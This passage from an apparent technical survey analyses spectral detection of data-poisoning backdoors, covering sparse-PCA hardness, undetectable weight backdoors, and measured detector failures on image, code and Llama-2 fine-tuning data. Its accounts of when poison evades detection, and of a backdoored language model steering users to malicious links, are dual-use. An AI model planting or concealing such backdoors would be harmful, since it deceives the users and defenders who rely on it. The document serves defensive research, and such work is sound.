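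Fast sparse methods improve on plain PCA only if the trigger is confined to fewer than roughly √(p/log p) of the p coordinates. This limit is about 33 coordinates when p = 10,000, 22 when p = 4,096 and only 4 when p = 64, so sparsity is of little use to a defender in the averaged representation.

### Checking one coordinate at a time

The simplest fast method, which Johnstone and Lu proposed, ignores correlations. The defender computes the variance of each coordinate and looks at the largest. The method is called diagonal thresholding because these variances are the diagonal entries of the sample covariance.

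Suppose the spike's k nonzero entries are equal in size. Each is then ±1/√k, and each affected coordinate has variance 1 + ℓ/k. The sample variance of a pure-noise coordinate has a standard error of √(2/n), so the largest of p such variances is about 1 + 2√(log p/n). The affected coordinates stand out when ℓ/k exceeds 2√(log p/n), which gives twice the fast threshold in the table.

In the example with 10,000 coordinates, at least one variance exceeds 1.064 about 5% of the time under pure noise. A spike of strength 0.74 raises each of the 20 affected variances to 1.037 on average, and at least one of them exceeds 1.064 about half the time. Diagonal thresholding can therefore detect a spike below the BBP threshold of 1. Identifying all 20 coordinates requires a strength of about 1.7. A defender who has the right coordinates can then run PCA on those alone.

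The same calculation applies to the earlier class of 5,000 images in 4,096 dimensions, where the top eigenvalue doesn't reveal the 50 poisoned examples 9σ from the clean mean. Spreading the 9σ shift evenly over ten coordinates moves each by 2.8σ and raises its variance by 8%. The cut-off for a 5% false-alarm rate is 8.7% above the normal variance, and at least one of the ten coordinates exceeds it about 99% of the time. If the shift is spread over 100 coordinates, each variance rises by less than 1%, and the test detects the poisoning little more than 5% of the time.

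(When clean activations are symmetric, checking the skewness of each coordinate would work even better. In the ten-coordinate case, the skewness is nearly six standard errors from zero, while the excess variance is only four.)

The 99% detection rate assumes that the defender knows the clean variance of every coordinate. If the defender estimates those variances from 5,000 verified clean examples, the rate falls to about 50%. Diagonal thresholding is still useful, because 5,000 examples are far too few for whitening in 4,096 dimensions. Whitening requires estimating the whole covariance matrix, which has more than eight million distinct entries, while diagonal thresholding requires only the 4,096 variances. Natural correlations between coordinates don't raise the false-alarm rate of diagonal thresholding above 5%, because the Bonferroni correction allows for any dependence.

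More elaborate fast methods use the correlations too. The best known is a semidefinite relaxation, which replaces each candidate direction v by the matrix vvᵀ, drops the requirement that the matrix come from a single direction, and limits the sum of its absolute entries to k instead of counting the nonzero ones. The resulting problem is convex and solvable in polynomial time. Its detection threshold has the same form as for diagonal thresholding, but a simplified version did much better in Berthet and Rigollet's simulations.

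Their guarantees for finite samples are much weaker than the figures in the table, which omit constants. If each kind of error is allowed a 5% chance, the guarantee for exhaustive search requires a strength of 0.70 in the example, five times the figure in the table. For the semidefinite method, the formula gives more than 1.9, but the theorem doesn't apply above 1, and plain PCA would detect a spike that strong anyway.

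### Searching pairs, triples and larger sets

A defender can search sets of more than one but fewer than k coordinates. In the example, checking every pair means trying about 100 million directions (50 million pairs, each with equal or opposite signs), which is easy for a computer. By the same calculation as before, checking pairs lowers the strength needed for an even chance of detection from 0.74 to about 0.5. Adding a third coordinate multiplies the work by several thousand. Trying all 20 coordinates together would lower the required strength to 0.3 or less if their entries are equal in size.

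Ding, Kunisky and colleagues (2019) analyse this trade-off in *Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA*. The sets must contain roughly k²/(ℓ²n) coordinates, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the spike strength ℓ makes them four times as large. The running time is exponential in the size of the sets. As the spike weakens, it increases smoothly from that of diagonal thresholding to that of exhaustive search.

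A defender with a lot of computing power can detect triggers somewhat below the threshold for fast algorithms, but the computation needed soon becomes impractical as the signal weakens.

### Why researchers believe the gap is real

Finding the largest k-sparse eigenvalue of an arbitrary matrix is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would yield fast methods for many other problems believed to have none. This result is about worst-case matrices, but a defender only needs a method that works on most random samples, and some problems that are hard in the worst case are easy on average. The argument for a gap therefore starts from a problem that seems to be hard on average.

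That problem is planted clique. It starts with m points, where each pair is joined with probability ½. Someone may then have secretly picked κ of the points and joined every pair among them to form a clique. The task is to detect whether this happened. Chance alone produces cliques of at most about 2 log₂ m points, or about 27 when m = 10,000, so an exhaustive search can detect anything larger. Fast methods are known only when κ is at least of order √m, which is 100 in this case. Researchers have tried many kinds of fast algorithm on smaller cliques since the 1990s without success.

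Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, show how to turn a planted-clique problem into a sparse PCA problem.

1. Choose two separate groups of points at random. One group will serve as examples and the other as coordinates.
2. Set an example's value in a coordinate to +1 if the two points are joined, and to −1 if they are not.
3. Add more coordinates filled with random values of +1 and −1.
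4. Multiply each example by a random sign.

Without a planted clique, every value is an independent coin toss. When a clique is planted, each example in the clique has the same value in all k of the clique's coordinates. Those coordinates vary together, which adds variance along a sparse direction. The added variance is about k − 1 times the share of examples in the clique.

The conversion is fast, so a fast test for sparse spikes whose threshold grew more slowly with k than those of known fast tests would also detect cliques much smaller than √m. If no fast method can detect such cliques, a fast test needs a spike about √k times stronger than a test with unlimited computation does. *Statistical and computational trade-offs in estimation of sparse principal components* (2014) uses a similar argument to show that the same barrier applies to a defender who wants to estimate the spike's direction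 as well as detect the spike.

This first reduction outputs values of +1 and −1, which aren't Gaussian, so it rules out only tests that have to work for a whole family of noise distributions. *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (Brennan and Bresler, 2019) closed most of this gap. A graph with a planted clique resembles the covariance matrix of sparse PCA data more than the data themselves, because a clique affects both rows and columns. The paper therefore converts the graph into a covariance matrix first and then into examples, which gives lower bounds for Gaussian data that match the known fast methods when the spike is very sparse. To cover every level of sparsity, it combines a different reduction with an earlier result for less sparse spikes. This full set of bounds applies to a version of the problem in which k and ℓ can vary slightly.

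The bounds for very sparse spikes can also hold if the planted-clique conjecture partly fails. If someone found a fast method for cliques of size m^0.4 but smaller ones remained hard, the known fast methods for sparse PCA would still be the best possible for very sparse spikes. However, the restriction to very sparse spikes is severe at practical sizes. Even under the usual conjecture, this result covers k only up to about n^(1/6), which is less than 5 for n = 10,000.

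Brennan, Bresler and Huleihel (2018), in *Reducibility and Computational Lower Bounds for Problems with Planted Sparse Structure*, used the conjectured hardness of the planted clique problem to argue that plain PCA is as good as any fast method when k, the number of coordinates the trigger affects, is well above √n, where n is the number of samples. For a class of 5,000 images, √n is about 71.

### Lower bounds for particular kinds of algorithm

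A second line of evidence, which doesn't depend on planted clique, comes from proofs that every algorithm in a broad family fails below the fast threshold. Brennan and Bresler cite such results for statistical query algorithms, which use only averages over the data, and for the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a series of increasingly powerful semidefinite relaxations.

Ding and colleagues studied tests that are polynomials in the data. A polynomial's degree is roughly the number of data entries it can combine at a time. For each degree, they bounded the largest possible ratio between a polynomial's average value on spiked data and its root-mean-square value on pure noise. If this ratio stays bounded as the data grow, no polynomial of that degree can reliably distinguish spiked data from noise. Their bounds match the running times of their search, which suggests that no algorithm could distinguish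 the two much faster.

The step from polynomials to all fast algorithms relies on the low-degree conjecture, which has since proved false in its general form. It claimed that, for sufficiently symmetric problems with a little added noise, if low-degree polynomials fail, then so does every fast algorithm. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted one version. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2026) refuted the standard one with a family of random graphs on which low-degree polynomials have no advantage. But a simple test based on the rank of a matrix recognises these graphs in time proportional to their size, even after random noise has changed a fixed share of the edges.

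The counterexamples to the low-degree conjecture don't yield a better algorithm for sparse PCA, and the reductions from planted clique don't rely on it. But a low-degree bound by itself is now weaker evidence of hardness than it seemed in 2019. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025), a survey written after the first refutation, uses the term "low-degree conjecture" loosely, for the belief that in some class of problems, no efficient algorithm succeeds where low-degree polynomials fail.

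Detection can also be easy when finding the direction seems hard. *Free Energy Wells and Overlap Gap Property in Sparse PCA* (2020) notes that a trivial test detects the spike in its setting when the spike's nonzero entries are all equal and positive, so low-degree bounds on detection don't apply there. It gives separate evidence that recovering the direction remains hard. This case may matter for neural networks because many use units whose outputs are never negative, and a trigger that mainly switches units on would produce a Δ with mostly positive entries.

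All of this evidence is conditional. Nobody expects a proof soon that planted clique is hard, because it would also prove that P does not equal NP. If P equals NP, planted clique can be solved in polynomial time.

### The same gap in robust estimation of a sparse mean

A similar gap appears when an adversary controls a fraction ε of the data and the defender estimates a mean that has at most k nonzero coordinates. Without an adversary there is no gap, because the defender can average each coordinate, set the small averages to zero, and get close to the best possible accuracy.

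When an adversary corrupts some of the examples, the defender needs a certificate that the corrupted examples haven't moved the mean. In the general problem, that certificate was a small top eigenvalue. For a sparse mean, only shifts along sparse directions matter, so a small k-sparse eigenvalue would be enough. To reduce the error to about ε, the defender must be able to detect an excess variance of about ε. The thresholds for sparse PCA then give the required sample sizes. The figures below ignore constant factors and use 4,096 dimensions, k = 20 and ε = 5%.

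| Method | Examples needed | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search over sparse directions | k log p/ε² | 67,000 |
| Known fast methods for a sparse mean | k² log p/ε² | 1.3 million |
| Filter that ignores sparsity | p/ε² | 1.6 million |

With k = 20 nonzero coordinates, sparsity barely reduces the number of examples a fast method needs. The reduction is larger for sparser means, and at k = 5 the fast methods need about 83,000 examples. The filter from *Outlier-Robust High-Dimensional Sparse Estimation via Iterative Filtering* needs a sample size that grows as k². Lower bounds for statistical query algorithms suggest that fast methods cannot avoid the factor of k², but this too is unproven.

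Berthet and Rigollet also consider an adversary who corrupts the covariance matrix directly and may change each entry by up to about √(log p/n). This makes exhaustive search worse and closes the gap between it and fast tests. No test can detect a spike weaker than 2k√(log p/n), and a fast test works above that level. With p = n = 10,000, the adversary may change each entry by only 3% of the noise variance. Real activations depart from the noise model by far more than that, so in practice even a defender with unlimited computing power might gain nothing from exhaustive search.

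### How far the hardness reaches poisoned data

Whether Δ is sparse depends on the coordinates. The grey pixel in the plane attack is a very sparse change to the image. Later layers combine values from all over the image, so the network's response to a small patch will usually be spread over many units. A few units might still learn to respond mainly to the trigger, in which case diagonal thresholding on the representation could work well. A defender can't predict which will happen from the size of the patch alone. Hayase and colleagues' periodic patterns cover the whole image, but they would be sparse if the defender described each image by its frequencies.

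Small triggers are sparse in the pixels, but the hard version of the problem rarely arises there. Sparse PCA is hard because the k coordinates could be any set, whereas a patch occupies neighbouring pixels. A 32 × 32 image has only 900 positions for a 3 × 3 patch, so a defender could check every one. A fixed single pixel is even easier to find. If 500 of 5,500 bird images have exactly the same shade of grey in the same place, counting the colours at each position would probably reveal it. The main difficulty with pixels, as described earlier, is that photographs vary so much for harmless reasons.

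Poison also shifts the class mean, which a pure variance spike doesn't do. If the defender knows the clean mean, testing the mean of each coordinate is fast. The test works when the number of poisoned examples, multiplied by the shift per coordinate in units of σ, exceeds about √(2n log p), which is about 290 for n = 5,000 examples in p = 4,096 dimensions. A shift of 0.6σ in a single coordinate would therefore be enough with 500 poisoned examples, but with 50 it would have to be nearly 6σ. If the defender has to estimate the clean mean from m verified examples, the required shift grows by the factor √(1 + n/m), as in the test of the whole mean.

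Smaller groups can fall within the hard region even when the clean mean is known. Without the random signs, Berthet and Rigollet's conversion produces data very close to a poisoned class, in which a few examples all have the value +1 in the same few coordinates. Suppose the graph has 10,000 points, including a clique of 60, and half of the points become examples while the other half become coordinates. Then about 30 of the 5,000 examples share a pattern on about 30 of the 5,000 coordinates.

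The means of these two groups of examples are about 5.5σ apart, but ℓ is only 0.18, far below the BBP threshold of 1. The pattern moves each affected coordinate's mean by less than half a standard error. It also leaves the variances almost unchanged, since every value is still +1 or −1. An exhaustive search would find the group, but no known fast method would do so reliably. But with a clique of 300, the group would have about 150 examples, and testing the coordinate means would detect it about 80% of the time.

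So the conjectured hardness could protect a few dozen poisoned examples, but not several hundred that shift the same coordinates noticeably. A few dozen can be enough for an attack, since Hayase and colleagues' periodic attack worked with 31 images. SPECTRE could detect their poison, however, because the trained network had separated it from the clean data much more widely than in this example.

The hardness results also concern random problems whose size grows without limit. They imply that no polynomial-time method works reliably as n, p and k all grow, but they don't rule out a practical method for one class of 5,000 images. For any fixed k, even exhaustive search takes polynomial time, although the exponent of p grows with k and makes the search impractical beyond the first few values of k. The results also don't cover a defender with extra information, such as a few known poisoned examples.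 In the clique example, three known members of the group would share all 30 coordinates of the pattern and about 620 others by chance, so the defender could exclude most coordinates from the search.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that, if sparse PCA is computationally hard, no efficient test can detect some backdoors in a model's weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) claims the same for pre-trained classifiers when the backdoored classifier is compared with the clean one after random noise is added to the clean one's weights.

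Both results concern an attacker who controls the weights. An attacker who can only add examples to the training set doesn't choose the weights directly, so neither result implies that poisoned data can be made undetectable. But both give a defender who receives a finished model from an untrusted supplier a reason to look for protection that doesn't depend on detection.

The removal method of Goldwasser and colleagues offers such protection for simple labelling rules. Their definition of success requires the repaired model to be accurate and to behave almost the same whether the original model was clean or backdoored, so an attacker's hidden choices have almost no influence on the result. The defender does not have to find the backdoor. The repair must also take fewer resources than training a clean model from scratch, since otherwise the defender would do that instead.

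They give two kinds of repair, both of which query the suspect model without looking at its weights. The first produces a new model. It requires the true labels to be close to a "Fourier-heavy" function of yes-or-no inputs, a family that includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. The second covers the linear and polynomial rules mentioned earlier and answers one query at a time, which can take much less computation.

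Randomised smoothing, an older defence, also queries a model at several random points and combines the answers, but it picks points close to the original input. An attacker can defeat it by corrupting the model's answers throughout that neighbourhood, which hardly affects accuracy on ordinary data. The attacker would have to corrupt the answers on a large share of all ordinary inputs to spoil the random points that Goldwasser and colleagues use, and this would noticeably reduce accuracy.

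Because the method uses only the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, it would work equally well against a backdoor from poisoned data. But it assumes that the label is close to a linear function of the input, and whether a photograph shows a bird is nowhere near a linear function of its pixels. The label is close to a linear function of the representation in the last hidden layer, but applying the method there wouldn't help, because a poisoned network has already given the marked planes representations similar to those of birds. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no such repair can work for every distribution of data.

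## How the predictions compare with measured results

Almost no studies have set out to test spiked-covariance theory on poisoned data, but several have run detectors under conditions where the theory predicts failure. Le and colleagues applied Tran and colleagues' detector to models that summarise code. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Suresh Tamang, September 2026) combined the same detector with clustering, using chest X-rays and CIFAR-10. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) filtered fine-tuning data for language models by scoring each example separately. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) compared four detectors on CIFAR-10.

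| Condition | What the theory predicts | What experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| Poison is about 9% of the class and well separated | Squared scores rank most poison above clean examples | A poisoned image outranked a clean one about 97% of the time (from Tamang's figures) |
| Poison is half the class | Squared scores do no better than chance | About 58% of the time (from the same figures) |
| Poison is the majority | Methods that look for a minority pick out clean examples | Two clustering filters did badly (Zhao and colleagues); no spectral detector tested |
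| Larger natural variation outranks weak poison | The first few eigenvectors miss it | At 1% poison, attacks succeeded 98% of the time after filtering with 1–3 eigenvectors and 11% with 10–50 (Le and colleagues) |
| Clean variance is unequal | Robust whitening helps | SPECTRE removed 96–100% of ordinary poison, and the unwhitened detector 54–98% (Qi and colleagues) |
| Poisoned and clean representations overlap | Ranking fails | The unwhitened detector removed 10–13% (Qi and colleagues) |
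| A clean class has natural subgroups | False alarms | Clustering flagged 3.0% and 3.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images in two of five runs, cause unknown (Tamang) |
| The spike is below the BBP threshold | The top eigenvalue stays at the edge of the bulk | Not measured |

### A class that is half poison

Tamang put a small white square near the corner of images from the other classes and gave them all the same false label. The attacks poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training set, with five runs at each rate. On CIFAR-10, all the poison went into one class of 5,000 images, so ε was 1/11, 1/3 and 1/2. The attack success rate was between 92% and 97%.

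The study measures ranking by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A random ranking would score 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the spectral AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.811 and then to 0.545 as the poisoning rate increased. At the highest rate, the clustering method flagged nothing. Tamang plausibly attributes the clustering failure to the method's rule of ignoring any cluster larger than 35% of its class. The spectral score has no such rule, so the paper calls its failure unexplained.

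Squaring the projections would explain this, because squared scores can't separate two groups of equal size. The spectral score therefore depends on the poison being a minority, even though it has no explicit size limit.

We have to adjust the reported figures before comparing them with this prediction. Tamang converts each score to a rank within its own class and then pools all the classes. The top images in every clean class therefore rank as high as the poisoned images, so even a perfect ranking within the poisoned class gives a pooled AUROC below 1. We know the class sizes, so we can calculate the highest possible pooled AUROC and recover the AUROC within the poisoned class.

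| Dataset and poisoning rate | ε | Reported AUROC | Highest possible | AUROC inside the poisoned class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 0.09 | 0.934 | 0.959 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 0.33 | 0.811 | 0.851 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 0.50 | 0.545 | 0.778 | 0.58 |
| Chest X-rays, 1% | 0.04 | 0.986 | 0.986 | 1.00 |
| Chest X-rays, 5% | 0.16 | 0.940 | 0.941 | 1.00 |
| Chest X-rays, 10% | 0.28 | 0.894 | 0.900 | 0.99 |

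The value of 0.58 is close to the 0.50 the theory predicts for ε = 1/2. The small excess could come from skewed projections, since the prediction assumes symmetric noise.

Another possible explanation, that the poisoned and clean images merged at the highest rate, seems unlikely. At ε = 1/3, clustering still caught 96% of the poison. If both groups have equal Gaussian noise, an AUROC of 0.94 at that share also implies that they are about 6.7 standard deviations apart along the top eigenvector. It would be odd if more poison made the network stop separating them. A plot of the signed projections would settle the question, because it should show two peaks if squaring is the cause and one if the groups have merged.

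The correction also shows that for the X-rays, the ranking inside the poisoned class stays almost perfect as poison increases, even though the reported AUROC falls from 0.986 to 0.894. In the one run at 5% poison that the paper reports in detail, all 145 images in the top tenth of the poisoned class were poisoned. Combining the scores with clustering raised the AUROC to at least 0.996 at every poison rate. Nearly all of that gain must have come from identifying the poisoned class, since the ranking within it had little room to improve.

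Squared scores detect marked images easily when those images make up about a tenth of a class. Chan and Ong tested Tran and colleagues' detector on nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with 500 marked images for each pair. After retraining, the attacks succeeded at most 7.2% of the time.

Using signed instead of squared projections isn't enough to fix the failure at ε = 1/2. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for federated learning, scores examples by their signed projections and flags those far above the mean. But the eigenvector may point away from the poison, which puts the poison below the mean. The poison also inflates the standard deviation of the class. However far the poison is from the clean examples, its average is at most √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations from the class mean, which is 3.2 at ε = 1/11 but only 1 at ε = 1/2. At ε = 1/2, a cut-off two standard deviations above the mean would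 therefore miss nearly all of the poison.

### Weak poison in code models

Le and colleagues attacked models that write short descriptions of Python functions. Each poisoned function contained a trigger and had the same description, which said that the function loads safely from disk. The trigger was a fixed piece of dead code (code that never affects what the program does), dead code generated at random from a grammar, or a set of changes adapted to each function. The attacks poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. Without a defence, all nine combinations of trigger type and poisoning rate succeeded every time.

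They tested 28 versions of the detector against each attack. The versions used 1 to 50 eigenvectors, took representations from CodeBERT or CodeT5, and deleted 10% or 15% of the data. They all used the same scoring rule, so the results don't show whether another rule would have worked better. The number of eigenvectors made a very large difference when 1% of the data was poisoned. The table gives the average attack success after filtering and retraining, with 95% confidence intervals.

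| Poisoned share | 1–3 eigenvectors | 10–50 eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% ± 3.2 | 10.8% ± 6.8 |
| 5% | 75.9% ± 11.7 | 82.2% ± 10.4 |
| 10% | 90.1% ± 7.9 | 91.7% ± 6.4 |

The first row matches the theory's prediction for a weak spike among unequal clean variances. Because the descriptions are free text, the data can't be divided by class label, and the natural differences among all the functions remain in the covariance. A poisoned group making up 1% of the data adds little variance, so its eigenvalue probably ranks below several that reflect these natural differences. SPECTRE needed many dimensions to find the weakest attacks in its tests, probably for the same reason.

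Length may be one of those ordinary differences. At 1% poison with the adaptive trigger, the poisoned functions that the detector missed in CodeBERT averaged 114 tokens, compared with 92 for those it caught. In CodeT5 the missed functions were shorter than the caught ones, so length seems to affect the scores in opposite directions in the two models.

Le and colleagues conclude that using a few eigenvectors works better at 5% and 10% poison. This is consistent with the theory, because a stronger spike should move up the ranking and the extra eigenvectors then add mostly noise. But the measured differences are only 6.4 and 1.5 points, well within the confidence intervals.

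Earlier work on code usually used 10 eigenvectors. The next table compares that setting with the best of the 28 settings for the attacks where attack success differed.

| Trigger and poisoned share | Attack success, usual setting | Attack success, best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed, 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Grammar, 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Grammar, 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adaptive, 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

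In the other four cases, both settings reduced attack success to zero. Le and colleagues report that the usual setting was suboptimal for six of the nine attacks, and that the best setting lowered attack success on those six by a further 41.67 points on average. Those six include one attack where both settings reached zero. Over all nine attacks, the average improvement is about 28 points. They chose the best setting by retraining a model for every candidate and measuring attack success, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

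A smaller test on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, is less convincing. With 1% poison and the grammar trigger, attack success fell from 100% to 50% when the number of eigenvectors rose from 10 to 50. But the data left after filtering was 99.9568% clean in both cases, so the drop may be due to chance. With the fixed trigger, the attack succeeded every time with either number of eigenvectors.

### The poison that remains

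The overlap formulas predict a detector's recall, which is the share of poison it catches. Le and colleagues found that recall was a poor guide to whether the attack still worked after retraining. Across all their experiments, recall had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the defence's success, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that was clean.

Across different poisoning rates, a backdoor's success depends on how much poison survives. If 10% of the data is poisoned and a detector removes 90% of that poison, about 1% of the remaining data is still poisoned, which was enough for every attack in the study. Against the fixed trigger at 5% poison, the best setting removed about 97% of the poison and left data that was 99.83% clean, but the attack still succeeded 28% of the time.

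(The study also reports a large gap between the two measures within a single poisoning rate, with correlations of −0.05 and 0.57 at 5% poison. That is hard to explain. If the rate and the number of deletions are fixed, the two measures rank detectors identically, and changing the deletions from 10% to 15% should alter the order only slightly.)

The number of poisoned images that can safely remain after filtering varies widely between attacks, as Qi and colleagues' results with 150 poisoned images show. In an attack whose trigger changed from image to image, Tran and colleagues' detector removed 87.8% of the poisoned images, leaving about 18, and the attack still succeeded 72.4% of the time after retraining. In another attack, the detector removed only 63.5% and left about 55, but attack success fell to 1.1%. The spectral theory can predict how many poisoned images remain, but not how many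 a given backdoor needs to work.

SPECTRE did better on all six ordinary attacks, as the theory of whitening would suggest. When the attacker designed the poison so that it would not separate from clean images, the share of poison that Tran and colleagues' detector removed fell to 10–13%.

### Scoring one example at a time

Zhao and colleagues designed GradSentry to look for a sign of poison within each example's gradient, without comparing examples with one another. They argue that clustering needs enough data to form reliable groups, that it fails when the poison is very rare or makes up the majority, and that comparing examples takes a lot of computation in large datasets.

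The gradient shows how training on one example would change the model's weights. GradSentry uses the weights W of the final layer, which turns the model's hidden state into scores for every possible next token. For one example, the gradient is

G = Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ)hₜᵀ,

where hₜ is the hidden state at position t, pₜ holds the predicted probabilities, and eₜ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. To save time, GradSentry keeps an eighth of the rows and an eighth of the columns. It then computes the top 16 singular values, divides them by their sum to get weights w₁, …, w₁₆, and calculates

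H = −(1/log 16) Σⱼ wⱼ log wⱼ.

This entropy is 0 when a single direction dominates the gradient and 1 when all 16 directions are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples tend to have higher entropy. They argue that this is because a clean example reinforces patterns the model already has, while a poisoned one also trains it to link the trigger to the attacker's output.

GradSentry decomposes a separate matrix for each example, so the eigenvalue theory used for spectral signatures doesn't apply to it. An example's score has no BBP threshold that depends on the number of examples, and the score doesn't change with the poisoned share. The other examples affect only the cut-off, which GradSentry places in the valley between two peaks in the distribution of scores. If there is no clear valley, it uses a cut-off of 0.7.

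The main experiments fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four question-answering datasets with four kinds of trigger. At 10% poison, GradSentry flagged every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, and the attacks never succeeded after training on the filtered data. It also flagged some clean examples. On three datasets, at least 94% of the flagged examples were poisoned, but on WebQA, a set of web search questions, only 53% to 58% were. When the data contained no poison, GradSentry kept 97% of it on average and 89% on WebQA.

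GradSentry also caught all the poison at every rate from 1% to 90%. Zhao and colleagues compare methods by F1, which combines the share of poison caught with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. When more than half the data was poisoned, GradSentry's average F1 was 98.8%, while two clustering filters, CUBE and GraCeFul, scored 50% or less. Methods that assume the smaller group is the poison are expected to fail in this case.

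Zhao and colleagues cite spectral signatures and SPECTRE as earlier work but ran neither, so their results can't show whether per-example scoring beats these spectral methods at ordinary poisoning rates.

The attacks may also have suited the method unusually well. They all added the same phrase to the answer, telling the user to click on a malicious link. The gradient is a sum of one term per token in the loss, so it has at most as many nonzero singular values as there are such tokens. Answers to factual questions are often a few words long, so a dozen extra tokens could raise the entropy even without a trigger. Zhao and colleagues tried diluting the signal with more ordinary text, and GradSentry still caught everything, but the answers still contained the malicious phrase. An attack that swaps one short answer for another of the same length would be a harder test.

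### What the studies don't measure

None of these studies reports the spike strength ℓ or the clean spectrum, so none tests the BBP threshold. Le and colleagues give neither the dimension of the representations nor any eigenvalues. Qi and colleagues report a silhouette score for each attack, but this score doesn't compare the separation with the noise in a sample covariance. The 2018 paper still comes closest to providing the missing data, giving the first three singular values for two attacks.

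In Tamang's CIFAR-10 runs, the representation has 8,192 dimensions and the poisoned class has 5,500 to 10,000 images, so γ falls from about 1.5 to 0.8 as the poison increases. If clean variance were equal in every direction, the AUROC of 0.97 at the lowest poisoning rate would imply a spike strength of about 2.3, compared with a threshold of 1.2. The implied strength at the middle rate would be about 11. On this rough estimate, all the attacks are above the threshold, and the experiment would need fewer poisoned images to bring the spike down to it.

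A detector may miss a group because the spike is below the threshold, because natural variation produces larger eigenvalues, or because the groups overlap too much to separate. Each problem needs a different remedy, and identifying which one occurred requires the spectrum.

Measuring the spectrum isn't technically difficult, since Ettori has already done it for language-model activations. Researchers running a poisoning study would also know which examples they had poisoned.

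### An experiment that would test the threshold

In ordinary experiments, adding poisoned images raises ε but also changes how the network represents the trigger, and so changes Δ. A direct test would separate these effects by training one network on a poisoned half of CIFAR-10 and then keeping it fixed. The other half provides 2,500 images per class that were not used in training.

1. Choose one class and compute its 64-dimensional averaged representations. Use 2,000 of the unseen clean images to estimate the clean mean and covariance, and whiten everything with them.
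2. Put the trigger on unseen images from other classes, pass them through the network and measure Δ after whitening.
3. Build test classes from the remaining clean images and the marked ones, with 8% of each class poisoned. Make some classes with 500 images and others with 125.
4. Shift the marked representations towards the clean mean by a chosen fraction of Δ, so that the distance between the groups takes many values from zero upwards.
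5. For each distance, record the top eigenvalue and the overlap between the top eigenvector and Δ, and average over many random draws.

Nadakuditi and Silverstein's formula, which allows for error in the estimated covariance, gives thresholds of ℓ = 0.44 for 500 images and 0.78 for 125. The top eigenvalue should therefore begin to rise when the groups are about 2.4 clean standard deviations apart in the larger classes and 3.3 in the smaller ones. With so few images the rise would be gradual, so the test is whether the two curves are shifted by roughly the predicted amount. Repeating the same draws without poison would show how far real activations depart from the noise model.

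Repeating the test without whitening would help show whether a detector misses the poison because of the threshold or because some clean direction has more variance. If clean variance is the cause, the distance at which the poison becomes the top eigenvector should depend mainly on the population covariance, so it should change little between classes of 500 and 125 images with the same poisoned share.

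A second stage would use ordinary attacks with 15 to 500 poisoned images, train a new network for each, and run the detector on the training data itself. Comparing these spectra with those of unseen images would show how strongly training on the tested images distorts the predictions. Recording attack success would show whether any working backdoor stays below the threshold. Such backdoors will probably be rare in 64 dimensions. They are more likely in the full 4,096 dimensions, but whitening there would require a much larger dataset than CIFAR-10.
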